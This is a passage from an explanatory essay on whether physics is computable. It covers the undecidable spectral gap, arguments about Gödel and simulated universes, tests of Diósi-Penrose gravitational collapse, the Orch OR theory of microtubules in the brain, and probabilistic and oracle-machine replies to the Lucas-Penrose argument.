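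6. The particles also have one spare state, with a total energy of exactly 0, and the forces combine the rest of the system with another that is known to be gapless. If the machine halts, the extra energy lifts everything except the spare state, which leaves a gap of at least 1. If it never halts, the gapless system's continuous range of energies starts at the bottom.

The theorem doesn't apply to any single finite piece of material. For a grid of a given size, the gap is the difference between the two lowest energies, which a program can calculate to any precision from a finite matrix. No program can determine, for every *n*, what happens to the gap as the grid grows without limit. But for any single value of *n*, some program gives the right answer, even for an infinite grid. Geroch and Hartle made the same observation about Fermat's conjecture, which was then unproved.

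The result limits what physicists can learn from simulations. As the grid gets larger, it can look more and more like a gapless system and then suddenly acquire a gap of 1. No program can always calculate the size where this happens, so physicists can't always infer the behaviour of a very large sample from smaller ones.

Copeland and colleagues cite the undecidability of the spectral gap as a reason why Penrose's hypothesis might be true without new physics. This supports the hypothesis only if the hypothesis is that some question about physics is undecidable. But Penrose's argument requires mathematicians to do something that no simulation of their brains would do. A brain has a definite size, and the spectral gap result doesn't prevent a program from calculating what a system of that size will do next.

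### Later work on the spectral gap

Cubitt and colleagues called their models "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of states, and they did not know whether the result would still hold if the forces changed slightly, or whether it applied to one-dimensional chains. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result to such chains, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extended it to forces that act the same way in different directions. Other physicists have proved that no program can always work out a material's phase diagram, which shows the conditions under which the material changes phase.

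All the earlier proofs about the gap specified what happens at the edges of the system, and the edges can create or remove a gap. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, June 2026) shows that whether a gap exists is still undecidable for an infinite chain with no edges. It also gives a program that calculates upper limits on the gap as close to the true value as desired. Suppose that the gap is either zero or at least 1. As with the halting problem, only one of the two answers can always be confirmed. If the gap is zero, the program will eventually confirm this by finding an upper limit below 1, but no program can always confirm that the gap is at least 1.

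In July 2026, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia found that the original one-dimensional result is extremely fragile (*Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*). In that construction, marker particles divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. A marker adds half a unit of energy, and the segment beside it lowers the energy by half a unit plus a small extra amount. The halves cancel exactly, so the extra amount determines how long the segments are, but it is at most 1/2^(2^w) for a segment of *w* particles.

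Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a small cost ε to every marker. If ε is a millionth of a unit, it outweighs the bonus for every segment of five or more particles. Whether the machine halts no longer matters beyond that length, so a program can determine whether the chain is gapped by checking a limited number of short chains. This works for any ε above zero, although a smaller ε means checking longer chains. No real material could have forces that cancel as perfectly as the original chain requires. Whether the two-dimensional result is equally fragile is an open question, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia suggest it may be more robust because its tile pattern is so rigid.

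### Whether Gödel's theorem rules out a simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much bolder conclusion from results like these. They argue from Gödel's theorem that no computer could simulate the universe:

1. A theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and rules of calculation from which even space and time would follow.
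2. It would be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem it could not prove every truth that it can express. The unprovable truths would include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of some black holes.
3. A complete theory has to account for these truths too. It therefore needs an "external truth predicate", a way of marking statements as true that no program could reproduce.
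4. A simulation is a program, so at most it could reproduce what follows from the axioms by calculation. It would leave out the truths that only the truth predicate supplies.
5. The universe is therefore "definitely not a simulation".

Faizal and colleagues cite Lucas and Penrose for the claim that human understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof, and they adopt Penrose's idea that people do this through quantum collapse. They also cite undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap problem, as support.

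Part of this is right. Because of Gödel's theorem, anyone who hopes for a theory that proves every truth about nature will be disappointed.

The fourth step is mistaken because, as Redden (2025) argues in *Provability vs. Execution*, it confuses what a theory can prove with what a program can carry out. Some questions about the Game of Life are undecidable, such as whether a given pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can still apply the rules and produce the next pattern. Redden concludes that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if a physical system's next state depended on the answer to an undecidable question.

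A simulation can reproduce a system's behaviour even if nobody can prove from the underlying theory that the system will behave that way. Let F be the correct theory of quantum gravity, and suppose that someone programs a laptop, with as much extra memory as it needs, to search F's theorems for a contradiction. If F is consistent, the search never succeeds, but by Gödel's second theorem F cannot prove this. A simulation of the universe would include the laptop and show it checking theorem after theorem without ever finding a contradiction. The simulating program doesn't have to prove that the search will fail, and Deutsch's principle doesn't require it to.

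In a short paper written as a personal project, Redden writes that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis". This is a weakness in the paper, because the thesis doesn't rule out any physical device, but the central objection doesn't depend on it.

Faizal and colleagues also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin. The theorem says that a theory cannot prove, for any particular string of symbols, that the string's complexity is above a certain limit. They take it to mean that a theory cannot decide any statement whose complexity is above that limit. But complex statements can be easy to prove. If *x* is a random number with a billion digits, the statement "x = x" is about as complex as *x* itself, but its proof takes one line.

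Faizal and colleagues also assume what they are trying to show. They define the truth predicate so that no program can list the truths it marks, and then say that nature contains it. If nature did contain it, some of nature would be non-computable, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think it does. The theorem leaves some truths without a proof, but nothing extra in nature is needed to make them true. The laptop finds no contradiction because F is consistent and the laptop follows its program.

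The undecidable problems also don't supply the "empirical backing" that Faizal and colleagues claim, because every experiment on a spectral gap uses a finite sample, and a program can calculate the gap of a finite sample. Their appeal to Lucas and Penrose doesn't help either, because it relies on the argument about mathematicians that Boolos, Chalmers and Koellner have criticised.

A law could still be non-computable in the way Redden's objection requires if each new state depended on the answer to an undecidable question, as in Penrose's polyomino universe. Faizal and colleagues suggest that gravity might make superpositions collapse by a non-computable process of this kind. This is essentially Penrose's proposal, and Gödel's theorem provides no independent evidence for it.

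## Whether there is non-computable physics in the brain

Since Gödel's theorem cannot show that collapse is non-computable, the evidence has to come from physics and biology. Penrose's proposal raises three questions:

- Does gravity make superpositions collapse?
- Do brains make use of these collapses?
- Does a non-computable rule determine how they turn out?

Penrose needs the answer to all three questions to be yes, and evidence for one yes is not evidence for the others. For example, gravity might cause collapse, but at random, or brains might be too warm and wet to use collapse at all.

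### Why a superposition might be unstable

In Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two places should put spacetime in a superposition of two slightly different shapes. Penrose thinks this conflicts with quantum theory, which describes how a state changes over time. The two spacetimes have no exact common time, because nothing determines which point in one corresponds to which in the other. He treats this mismatch as an uncertainty in the superposition's energy. Unstable particles also have slightly uncertain energies, and the greater the uncertainty, the sooner they decay.

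By analogy, Penrose expects the superposition to decay into one of its two alternatives after an average time of

τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

Hameroff and Penrose explain in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014) that E_G measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. If two copies of the object started in exactly the same place and attracted each other only by gravity, E_G would be the energy needed to pull them apart to the two positions in the superposition. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier derived the same formula from limits on how precisely anyone can measure a gravitational field.

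For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, in two places that are far apart compared with its size, E_G = 6GM²/5R. A water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre has a mass of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg, so E_G is 1.4 × 10⁻³³ joules and τ is about 0.075 seconds. The time depends very strongly on size:

| Object | Mass | Average time to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon nucleus | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kg | 260,000 years |
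| Droplet, radius 0.0001 mm | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 2 hours |
| Droplet, radius 0.001 mm | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 0.075 seconds |
| Droplet, radius 0.01 mm | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² kg | less than a millionth of a second |

This would explain why atoms can be in two places at once but cats can't. The obvious test is to put a droplet or crystal in two places at once and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and others proposed doing this with a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kg, for which the formula predicts collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. Nobody has yet isolated an object that heavy from its surroundings for long enough.

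### Looking for the radiation from collapse

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, tested this kind of collapse indirectly. Penrose's formula gives how long a superposition lasts but doesn't describe how it collapses. Diósi supplied an equation for that, in which collapse is random and continually gives particles tiny kicks. Charged particles emit radiation when kicked, so all ordinary matter should emit a few X-rays and gamma rays. The experimenters therefore didn't have to create a superposition.

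The team used a germanium detector, surrounded by copper and lead, in the Gran Sasso laboratory under a mountain in Italy. The rock blocks all but about a millionth of the cosmic rays. They recorded for about 62 days and compared the result with a detailed simulation of the radioactivity they expected from the equipment.

The predicted amount of radiation depends on R₀, the distance over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. Without some spreading, E_G would be infinite for point particles and every superposition would collapse instantly. Diósi's later versions leave R₀ as an unknown constant. Penrose takes it to be the natural spread in a nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the germanium crystal.

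The radiation grows as 1/R₀³, so by the team's formula Penrose's value implies about 140,000 extra photons in the range they analysed. They counted 576 in total, and expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. They concluded that R₀ must be at least eleven times Penrose's value. Two later experiments raised the limit further, as Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) report in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*

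| Experiment | Material | Lowest R₀ allowed, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium, copper and lead | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 (corrected 2023) | Germanium | 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Donadi and colleagues wrote that their result ruled out Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation". Curceanu and colleagues, including several members of the same team, explain that the result excludes only the combination of Diósi's random kicks with Penrose's value of R₀. The result still allows Diósi's equation with a larger R₀, and might also allow versions in which the kicks contain fewer high frequencies. The formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G was "not tested at all".

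In Penrose's own view, a collapse acts backwards in time, so the particle was always roughly where it ended up and gets no kick that would make it radiate (McQueen 2023, *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*). Penrose has not worked this idea out mathematically. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a deterministic model of gravitational collapse that also predicts no radiation.

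Curceanu and colleagues are right about the logic. But Penrose's version has survived mainly because it has no equation that predicts radiation or any other effect researchers could look for, so its survival is not much evidence that it is true.

### Where the collapse would happen

When Penrose first suggested that the brain uses collapse, he had no particular part of the brain in mind. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, proposed microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and carry materials around inside them. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose call their joint theory "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR. It works roughly as follows:

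1. Signals arriving at a neuron set the electrical or magnetic states of its tubulins.
2. Many tubulins, in many neurons, enter a shared superposition and carry out a quantum computation.
3. When the superposition has lasted for about ħ/E_G, it collapses, which selects one state for each tubulin.
4. The selected states influence whether the neurons fire, and the collapse is also a moment of conscious experience.

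Hameroff and Penrose originally set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. In the table of collapse times, one carbon nucleus takes 260,000 years to collapse. The E_G of separate nuclei add up, so collapse in 25 milliseconds takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ carbon nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as about 9,000 carbon atoms, so this is about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, the superposition has to extend over about 20,000 neurons.

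These figures come from treating each nucleus as a compact ball about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres in radius. If its mass is spread over a much larger radius R₀, shifting it by the width of a nucleus barely changes the mass distribution, and E_G becomes tiny. McQueen reports that members of the Gran Sasso team repeated the calculation with an R₀ that their experiment allows, and found that the superposition would need 4 × 10²³ tubulins. The whole brain has about 10¹⁹. McQueen agrees that this refutes one version of the theory, but points out that nobody had defended it.

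Even Penrose's own value of R₀ requires too many tubulins. For such small shifts, the number needed grows as R₀³, so reducing R₀ by a factor of eleven, to the spread of a nucleus in a cold germanium crystal, still leaves about 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, or thirty times the number in a brain. The spread is unlikely to be much smaller in a warm protein.

Larger movements of the nuclei would help the theory. In its early versions, each tubulin switched between two shapes. *Penrose-Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness is not biologically feasible* (2009) criticised this idea. Hameroff and Penrose have since dropped the shape changes, which would take energy and produce heat, and now rely on electrical or magnetic states that hardly move the nuclei. In *The revised Penrose-Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* (2014), Reimers,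 McKemmish and colleagues called the new version "not scientifically justified".

### How long a superposition could last in a brain

A superposition in the brain also has to survive until gravity makes it collapse. Every molecule that collides with an object carries away information about where the object is, which destroys the interference between its possible positions. Physicists call this decoherence, and Hameroff and Penrose accept that their theory requires the superposition to be protected from it.

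In 1999, Max Tegmark, in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how much time there is. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all those ions in two places at once, about 10 nanometres apart, and collisions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For an electrical disturbance moving along a microtubule, Tegmark used the formula

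τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s).

Here *a* is the distance to the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid, *m* is that ion's mass, *q* is its charge and *T* is the temperature. *N* is the number of charges in the superposition, *s* is the distance between their two positions, and ε₀ and *k* are physical constants. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thoughts and movements take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is not a quantum computer.

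In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about firing neurons, which play no part in Orch OR, but objected that he had analysed the wrong process in microtubules. He had assumed that *s* was at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, whereas in Orch OR it is about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less. They also replaced his free charges with tubulin's dipole, a separation of positive and negative charge whose effect is weaker at a distance, and allowed for water weakening electrical forces. These changes lengthened the time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They estimated that the superposition could last 10 to 100 milliseconds if a gel forms around bundles of microtubules and keeps ions further away.

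They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, whereas physicists cool quantum devices to make superpositions last longer. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that this objection gets the temperature regime wrong. The dispute matters little for a brain, which stays at about 37°C.

The objection about *s* is fair, but their longer estimate has a serious weakness because it uses the dipole of individual tubulins. The theory needs billions of tubulins in a single superposition, which the surroundings can destroy by interacting with any one of them. Without the gel, even their estimate is hundreds of times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse.

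In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose suggested how their theory could work with a much shorter superposition. Two microtubule vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 million cycles per second would drift in and out of step 40 times a second, and the superposition would then have to last only about 10⁻⁷ seconds. But a faster collapse requires a larger E_G. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, this raises the number of tubulins needed to about 10¹⁵, or one in every ten thousand of the brain's tubulins. That figure again depends on treating nuclei as compact balls.

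### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues. Hameroff and Penrose think the gases do this by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. Biologists have tested this part of the theory most.

In one experiment, researchers measured how far energy from light travels between molecules of tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the distance was 6.6 nanometres in untreated microtubules, 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with etomidate. Ma and Wang think quantum effects explain the untreated distance more naturally than ordinary hopping from molecule to molecule. However, a tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so the energy travelled less than the length of one. This doesn't show that billions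 of tubulins in thousands of separate cells can share a superposition.

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave some rats a microtubule-stabilising drug, then exposed all the rats to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. Ma and Wang report that a later study broadly replicated and extended this in mice with other drugs. They also cite a study in which surgical patients who had previously received taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that also stabilise microtubules, showed a changed sensitivity to anaesthetic gases.

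Wiest (2025), who also worked on the rat experiment, argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that results like these support Orch OR. He also cites what he calls direct evidence of entanglement in living human brains, an unusual signal in magnetic resonance scans that occurred in time with the heartbeat. Critics reply that blood flow and the brain's pulsing could produce such a signal without entanglement. Ma and Wang found no published independent replication.

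The animal results are good evidence that microtubules affect anaesthesia, but not that they do so through quantum effects. Microtubules carry materials to the synapses, where neurons communicate, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons respond to anaesthetics without involving quantum effects. Ma and Wang note that most of the evidence for quantum effects comes from microtubules outside the living brain. They want independent laboratories to repeat the experiments and publish their plans in advance.

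*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes a more specific test. Large networks of microtubules seem to emit light cooperatively, and anaesthetics should weaken this effect more at higher doses and let it return when they wear off. If stronger anaesthetics also weakened it more, a quantum role in anaesthesia would be more plausible, but this would not show that gravity was involved. Ordinary quantum theory already covers the absorption and emission of light, and a program can calculate its predictions.

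### What would count as evidence of non-computability

A successful test of the collapse formula would not test Penrose's main claim, that collapse is non-computable. Suppose physicists found that droplets in two places collapse after 0.075 seconds on average. In the simplest model, the fraction that have not yet collapsed after a time *t* is e^(−t/τ), where τ is that average, so about 13.5 per cent remain after 0.15 seconds. A program can calculate this fraction to any precision. It can also calculate the probability of every result from Diósi's equation, given computable constants. The collapse models that experimenters have tested so far are all random in this way, and Penrose's argument requires something other than randomness. A deterministic model would not necessarily help him either, since most deterministic laws that physicists use are computable.

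Hameroff and Penrose describe the moment of collapse as random, like radioactive decay. They suggest that "non-computational new physics" might select the outcome, but they do not propose a rule for it. They also say that an object's surroundings normally take part in the collapse and add enough randomness to completely hide any such rule. Ordinary quantum experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against one.

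To look for non-computable physics in collapse, physicists would need to prepare the same well-isolated superposition many times and record which alternative occurred, writing 0 for left and 1 for right. If the results differed reliably from coin tosses, that would be a major discovery about collapse, but it would not show non-computability. For example, the pattern 010101… would be new physics, but a very short program can print it. Even a much stranger record could not settle the matter alone, because every finite record is computable.

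Much better evidence would come from a theory that specified in advance what the outcomes mean. Deutsch imagined such a theory for a device that solves the halting problem, and here the superposition would be the device. Physicists would encode a program in its starting state, and it would collapse to 1 if the program eventually halts and to 0 if it never does. They could test this on a hundred programs whose behaviour mathematicians had already worked out. The chance of getting every answer right by guessing is about 1 in 10³⁰. Even after a perfect score, the theory would still need support from other tests.

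Biologists would also have to find such collapses in neurons and show that they affect what people judge to be true. They could test for an effect by blocking the collapses without otherwise disturbing the neurons, and seeing whether people lost some mathematical ability. Nobody can attempt any of this yet, because Penrose has not said what rule the collapses follow.

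## Whether a discrete or quantum account of nature would defeat the Lucas-Penrose argument

Until someone proposes such a rule, nobody can check whether it is computable. But one can ask what would happen to Penrose's argument if nature turned out to be discrete, or if ordinary quantum theory turned out to cover everything in the brain. The answer depends on three claims that cannot all be true:

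- No program can match human mathematical understanding.
- Understanding is the work of the brain, which is a finite physical system.
- A program can simulate any finite physical system to any precision.

If the brain produces mathematical understanding and a program can simulate the brain, the program can produce the same mathematics as the person. If chance plays a part, the program can calculate the probability of everything the person might write. Both premises therefore can't be true if, as the Lucas-Penrose argument concludes, no program can match human mathematical understanding. Anyone who accepts two of these three claims has to reject the third.

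Penrose thinks some finite physical systems cannot be simulated by any program. Deutsch thinks universal computers can simulate brains, so he holds that some program could understand. Gödel and Lucas gave up the claim that the brain fully accounts for human understanding. According to Copeland and colleagues, Gödel thought the brain must be "a computing machine connected with a spirit", and Lucas was happy to conclude that "no scientific enquiry can ever exhaust" the human mind.

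### What computable physics would show

Suppose physicists found overwhelming evidence that every finite system is computable. Anyone who thinks it is brains that understand would then have to conclude that Penrose's argument about mathematicians contains a mistake, but they wouldn't know where. Similarly, physicists know from the conservation of energy that a perpetual motion machine won't work, but they still have to study the inventor's plans to find the faulty part.

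The mistake could lie in several places. In one version of the reasoning, as Chalmers reconstructs it, we know that we are sound and that the system F captures our reasoning, so we know that F is sound. He has doubts about whether we know that we are sound, but he finds it much less plausible that we could know that F captures our reasoning.

Turing questioned whether a thinking machine has to be sound at all. Hodges (2007), in *Alan Turing*, points to a remark of 1946 that a computer could play "very good chess" if it sometimes made serious mistakes. In a lecture the next year, Turing argued that Gödel's theorem becomes irrelevant once mistakes are possible. (Copeland and colleagues think Turing's main objection was a different and subtler one.)

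In *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium, Aaronson applies the point about mistakes to his own judgments of consistency. He is very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, ZF also seems consistent to him, and he has no idea about one much stronger system. He forms these opinions by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a program from doing the same.

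None of these objections relies on physics, so critics can reject Penrose's argument without knowing whether nature is computable. Anyone who finds the argument convincing has a reason to expect non-computable physics, but that reason depends on the argument's premises, which face strong objections.

At the symposium, Penrose suggested dropping Gödel's theorem and relying on his argument that natural selection could not have produced an algorithm for mathematics. Aaronson answered that claims about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology.

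### A finite life gives finitely many answers

One objection to Penrose needs almost no physics. Aaronson, in *Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)*, counts the human lives that anyone could possibly live. Suppose that nobody lives longer than T seconds, that each second contains K moments, and that at each moment the brain receives one of A possible inputs and produces one of B possible outputs. Then the number of possible lives is at most

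(AB)^(KT).

Neurons fire at most about once per millisecond, so K is probably below 1,000. To be safe, Aaronson allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for both K and T, and the total is still finite.

For example, suppose a mathematician communicates only by text, reading or typing ten characters a second for 80 years, or about 25 billion characters in total. With 100 different characters, there are about 10^(50 billion) possible records of such a life. For every incomplete record, a table could list what the mathematician would type next, or the probability of each character if chance is involved. Like the table for the box of three lamps, this table is a program. It could never fit in the observable universe, but its size doesn't matter to the argument. As Aaronson points out in a comment below his blog post *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 10.5*, Penrose denies that any algorithm could simulate a person,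 including algorithms that people can't understand.

Even if neurons contained an oracle for the halting problem, a mathematician's answers over one lifetime would still fit in a table. This objection therefore shows that nothing mathematicians ever achieve could prove the brain's physics uncomputable, but it is no evidence that the physics is computable.

### Whether the ideal mathematician is still a physical system

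As Penrose told his critics in 1996, his argument concerns what mathematicians could see to be true in principle, given enough time and care, rather than what they could see in a single lifetime. This idealization is reasonable. People say that a pocket calculator can add any two numbers, although its display has room for only eight digits. Turing machines are idealized too, since no real computer has an endless tape, and an argument that grants computers unlimited memory can grant it to mathematicians as well.

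But an idealization has to keep something fixed. An engineer who imagines a bigger calculator keeps the circuit design and adds digits. The obvious equivalent for a mathematician is to keep the brain as it is, stop it from ageing, and supply endless time and paper. Suppose the brain has finitely many states, a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, and the eyes take in a limited amount of the page at once. Then the mathematician follows a finite table, like Turing's clerk. So in a discrete, deterministic world, even this immortal mathematician could do nothing that a program can't.

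Penrose could reply that the brain should be allowed to grow as well, much as Gödel thought that a mind's states might multiply without limit. Whether the brain is computable would then depend on how it grows. If new tissue obeys the same finite, local rules as the old, Gandy's theorem applies and the growing brain is computable. If each stage of growth depended on the answer to a tiling problem, as in Penrose's polyomino universe, it might not be. Discreteness alone would therefore not defeat Penrose's argument, but discreteness combined with local causes and a fixed rule would, provided that the brain produces understanding.

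Another way to idealize a mathematician is to imagine one who never makes a mistake and eventually sees every truth that human insight can reach. This sets a standard for mathematicians, but it doesn't describe what a brain would do with more time. A brain with endless time might repeat the same mistake forever, just as a calculator with a faulty circuit keeps giving wrong answers however many digits it has. Penrose would have to show that a suitably extended physical brain would meet the standard. If he can't, the argument shows at most that the standard is not computable, and it has no consequences for physics.

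### Why random quantum events do not help

Real brains probably don't follow a deterministic table. If quantum theory is right, some of what happens in them is random, and an endless record of fair coin tosses is almost certainly not computable. But in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that machines with fair coins can decide only what ordinary machines can. Randomness therefore doesn't seem to help Penrose, even though it would be a process in ordinary physics that no program can reproduce.

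Phillips sets out their definitions in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*. A machine reads an endless series of random 0s and 1s and prints symbols. Under the first definition, it lists the set of all symbols that it has a better than even chance of eventually printing. Under the second, it lists a set if it has a chance above zero of printing exactly that set. If the probability of a 1 is a computable number, such as ½, a machine without random input can list the same set in either case.

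For yes-or-no questions, the proof uses the same method by which a Turing machine can simulate Deutsch's quantum computer. Suppose that a coin-tossing machine answers each question correctly with a probability above ½. An ordinary program follows every possible series of tosses until more than half of the series of some length lead to the same answer, then gives that majority answer.

For example, suppose the machine answers a certain question by tossing a fair coin until it gets heads, then saying "yes" if the number of tosses was odd and "no" if it was even. The chance of "yes" is 2/3.

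| Tosses | Possible series | Lead to "yes" | Lead to "no" | No answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

After three tosses, five of the eight possible series have led to "yes", so the program answers "yes" and stops. Later tosses can't change this, because the machine has already given its answer in those five cases. In general, the share of series that lead to the right answer must eventually pass one half, and the share that lead to the wrong answer never can, because the probability of the right answer is above ½.

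Suppose a brain with unlimited paper obeyed quantum theory, with computable probabilities, and had at least a 51 per cent chance of correctly answering any question about whether a program halts. A program could then solve the halting problem by computing which answer the brain was more likely to give. No program can solve the halting problem, so on some questions the brain must do no better than a coin toss.

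Bienvenu's *Probabilistic algorithms in computability theory* gives a version of the theorem for infinite sequences. If a machine with random bits has a nonzero chance of printing a particular sequence, then that sequence is computable. Even if the chance is only one in a million, some initial string of random bits must raise it above one half. A program can contain that string and then find each digit by majority vote.

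Phillips thinks the theorem must be "nonsense", because a fair coin almost certainly produces a non-computable sequence. But he confuses producing some non-computable sequence with producing a particular one. A coin will almost certainly produce a different sequence each time. The chance that two runs agree on their first hundred tosses is about 1 in 10³⁰, and the chance of getting a particular endless sequence chosen in advance is zero.

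As Bienvenu explains, randomness can help with tasks that have many acceptable answers. One such task is to print a non-computable sequence, where any such sequence will do. Repeated coin flips can produce one, although no program can. But the mathematical questions that matter to Penrose each have a single right answer, on which he expects all mathematicians to agree.

The theorem has one important exception, which is that a coin-tossing machine can list sets that no program can list if the probability of a 1 is not computable. Quantum randomness could therefore help Penrose if some of nature's probabilities were non-computable, but the help would come from the values of those probabilities and not from chance. The qubit whose frequency encodes the halting problem relies on a non-computable number in the same way.

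### Whether quantum randomness is more than chance

Calude and Svozil argue in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* that an ideal quantum device that produces random bits for ever can never produce a computable sequence. This is stronger than the usual claim that such a sequence has probability zero, since in ordinary probability theory a fair coin could still land heads every time. Calude and Svozil think quantum theory rules out that sequence and every other one a program can print, including the binary digits of π.

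Calude and Svozil rely on a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967. It shows that, for a quantum system with at least three distinguishable states, the possible measurements cannot all have definite results in advance unless some results depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. Calude and Svozil argue that if a program could print the device's results, each result would have been definite in advance, which contradicts the theorem.

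*Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* develops this argument further. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) notes that the absence of definite values is partly an assumption. One can keep definite values by accepting influences that act at a distance, or results that depend on what else the experimenter measures. The 2014 paper also shows that a series of unpredictable results can be computable.

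The inference from a matching program to values that were definite before measurement seems weak. Every finite record of coin tosses matches the output of some program, and nobody concludes from this that the results existed before the tosses. It isn't clear why an infinite record should be different. *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012) says that a matching program would let us predict every result with certainty, but we could do that only if we knew which program it was.

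Even if Calude and Svozil are right, their result doesn't help Penrose. They compare the quantum sequence with H, whose *n*th digit is 1 exactly when the *n*th program halts. A program can get infinitely many digits of H right by answering only for programs that obviously halt. By their argument, no program can do this for the quantum sequence, so it is even harder to predict than H. But the quantum digits aren't connected to any question, unlike those of H, which would settle every halting question. Calude and Svozil say their result leaves open whether quantum bits could make computers more powerful. They also assume the bits are fair and independent, and the 1956 theorem shows that such bits make no new question decidable.

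Some questions about quantum measurements are undecidable. Copeland and colleagues cite a proof by Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin that no program can determine, for every repeated quantum measurement, whether there is a series of results that can never occur. A program can determine this for classical measurements. But the question covers series of every possible length, and a program can still calculate the probability of any particular series.

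If ordinary quantum theory, with computable constants, describes everything in the brain, Penrose's argument fails just as it does in a discrete world with local causes. Penrose accepts that the present theory doesn't include the non-computable process he needs, which is why he expects objective reduction to follow a non-computable rule.

### Whether any physics could satisfy the argument

Copeland has argued since 1998 that a non-computable rule would not be enough either. Penrose's argument is supposed to show that mathematicians don't use any knowably sound procedure that a Turing machine can carry out. Copeland and colleagues point out that the same reasoning works for oracle machines.

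Suppose mathematicians use a system whose theorems can be listed by a machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem. Gödel's construction then gives a program for that machine which never halts, although the system can't prove this. Mathematicians who know the system is sound can see that the program never halts, so they are not using that system. The same argument applies to machines with a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

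Penrose's argument faces a serious problem because he thinks the brain obeys definite physical laws. Suppose physicists found the non-computable rule he hopes for, and biologists showed that brains use it. A machine with an oracle for that rule could then simulate a brain. But by Penrose's own reasoning, mathematicians could recognize a truth that this machine cannot prove, so the machine would not match them after all. Copeland and colleagues conclude that the argument reduces to absurdity, since it rules out every physical system anyone could propose as the mind.

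Penrose noticed the difficulty in *Shadows of the Mind* and answered that human understanding need not be as powerful as any oracle machine, and that physicists need only look for "something that is not equivalent to any specific oracle machine". Copeland and colleagues take him to mean that the mind's power lies somewhere between Turing machines and machines that can solve the halting problem. Logicians have known since the 1950s that there are problems of intermediate difficulty, which no Turing machine can solve but whose solution would not solve the halting problem. Copeland and colleagues call this position coherent and say it might even be true. But a machine with an oracle for one of these problems is still an oracle machine, so the argument rules it out as well.

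Taken literally, Penrose's answer requires something impossible. If the laws of physics determine which statements an ideal mathematician would accept, those statements form a definite list, and an oracle machine that can consult the list will give the same answers as the mathematician.

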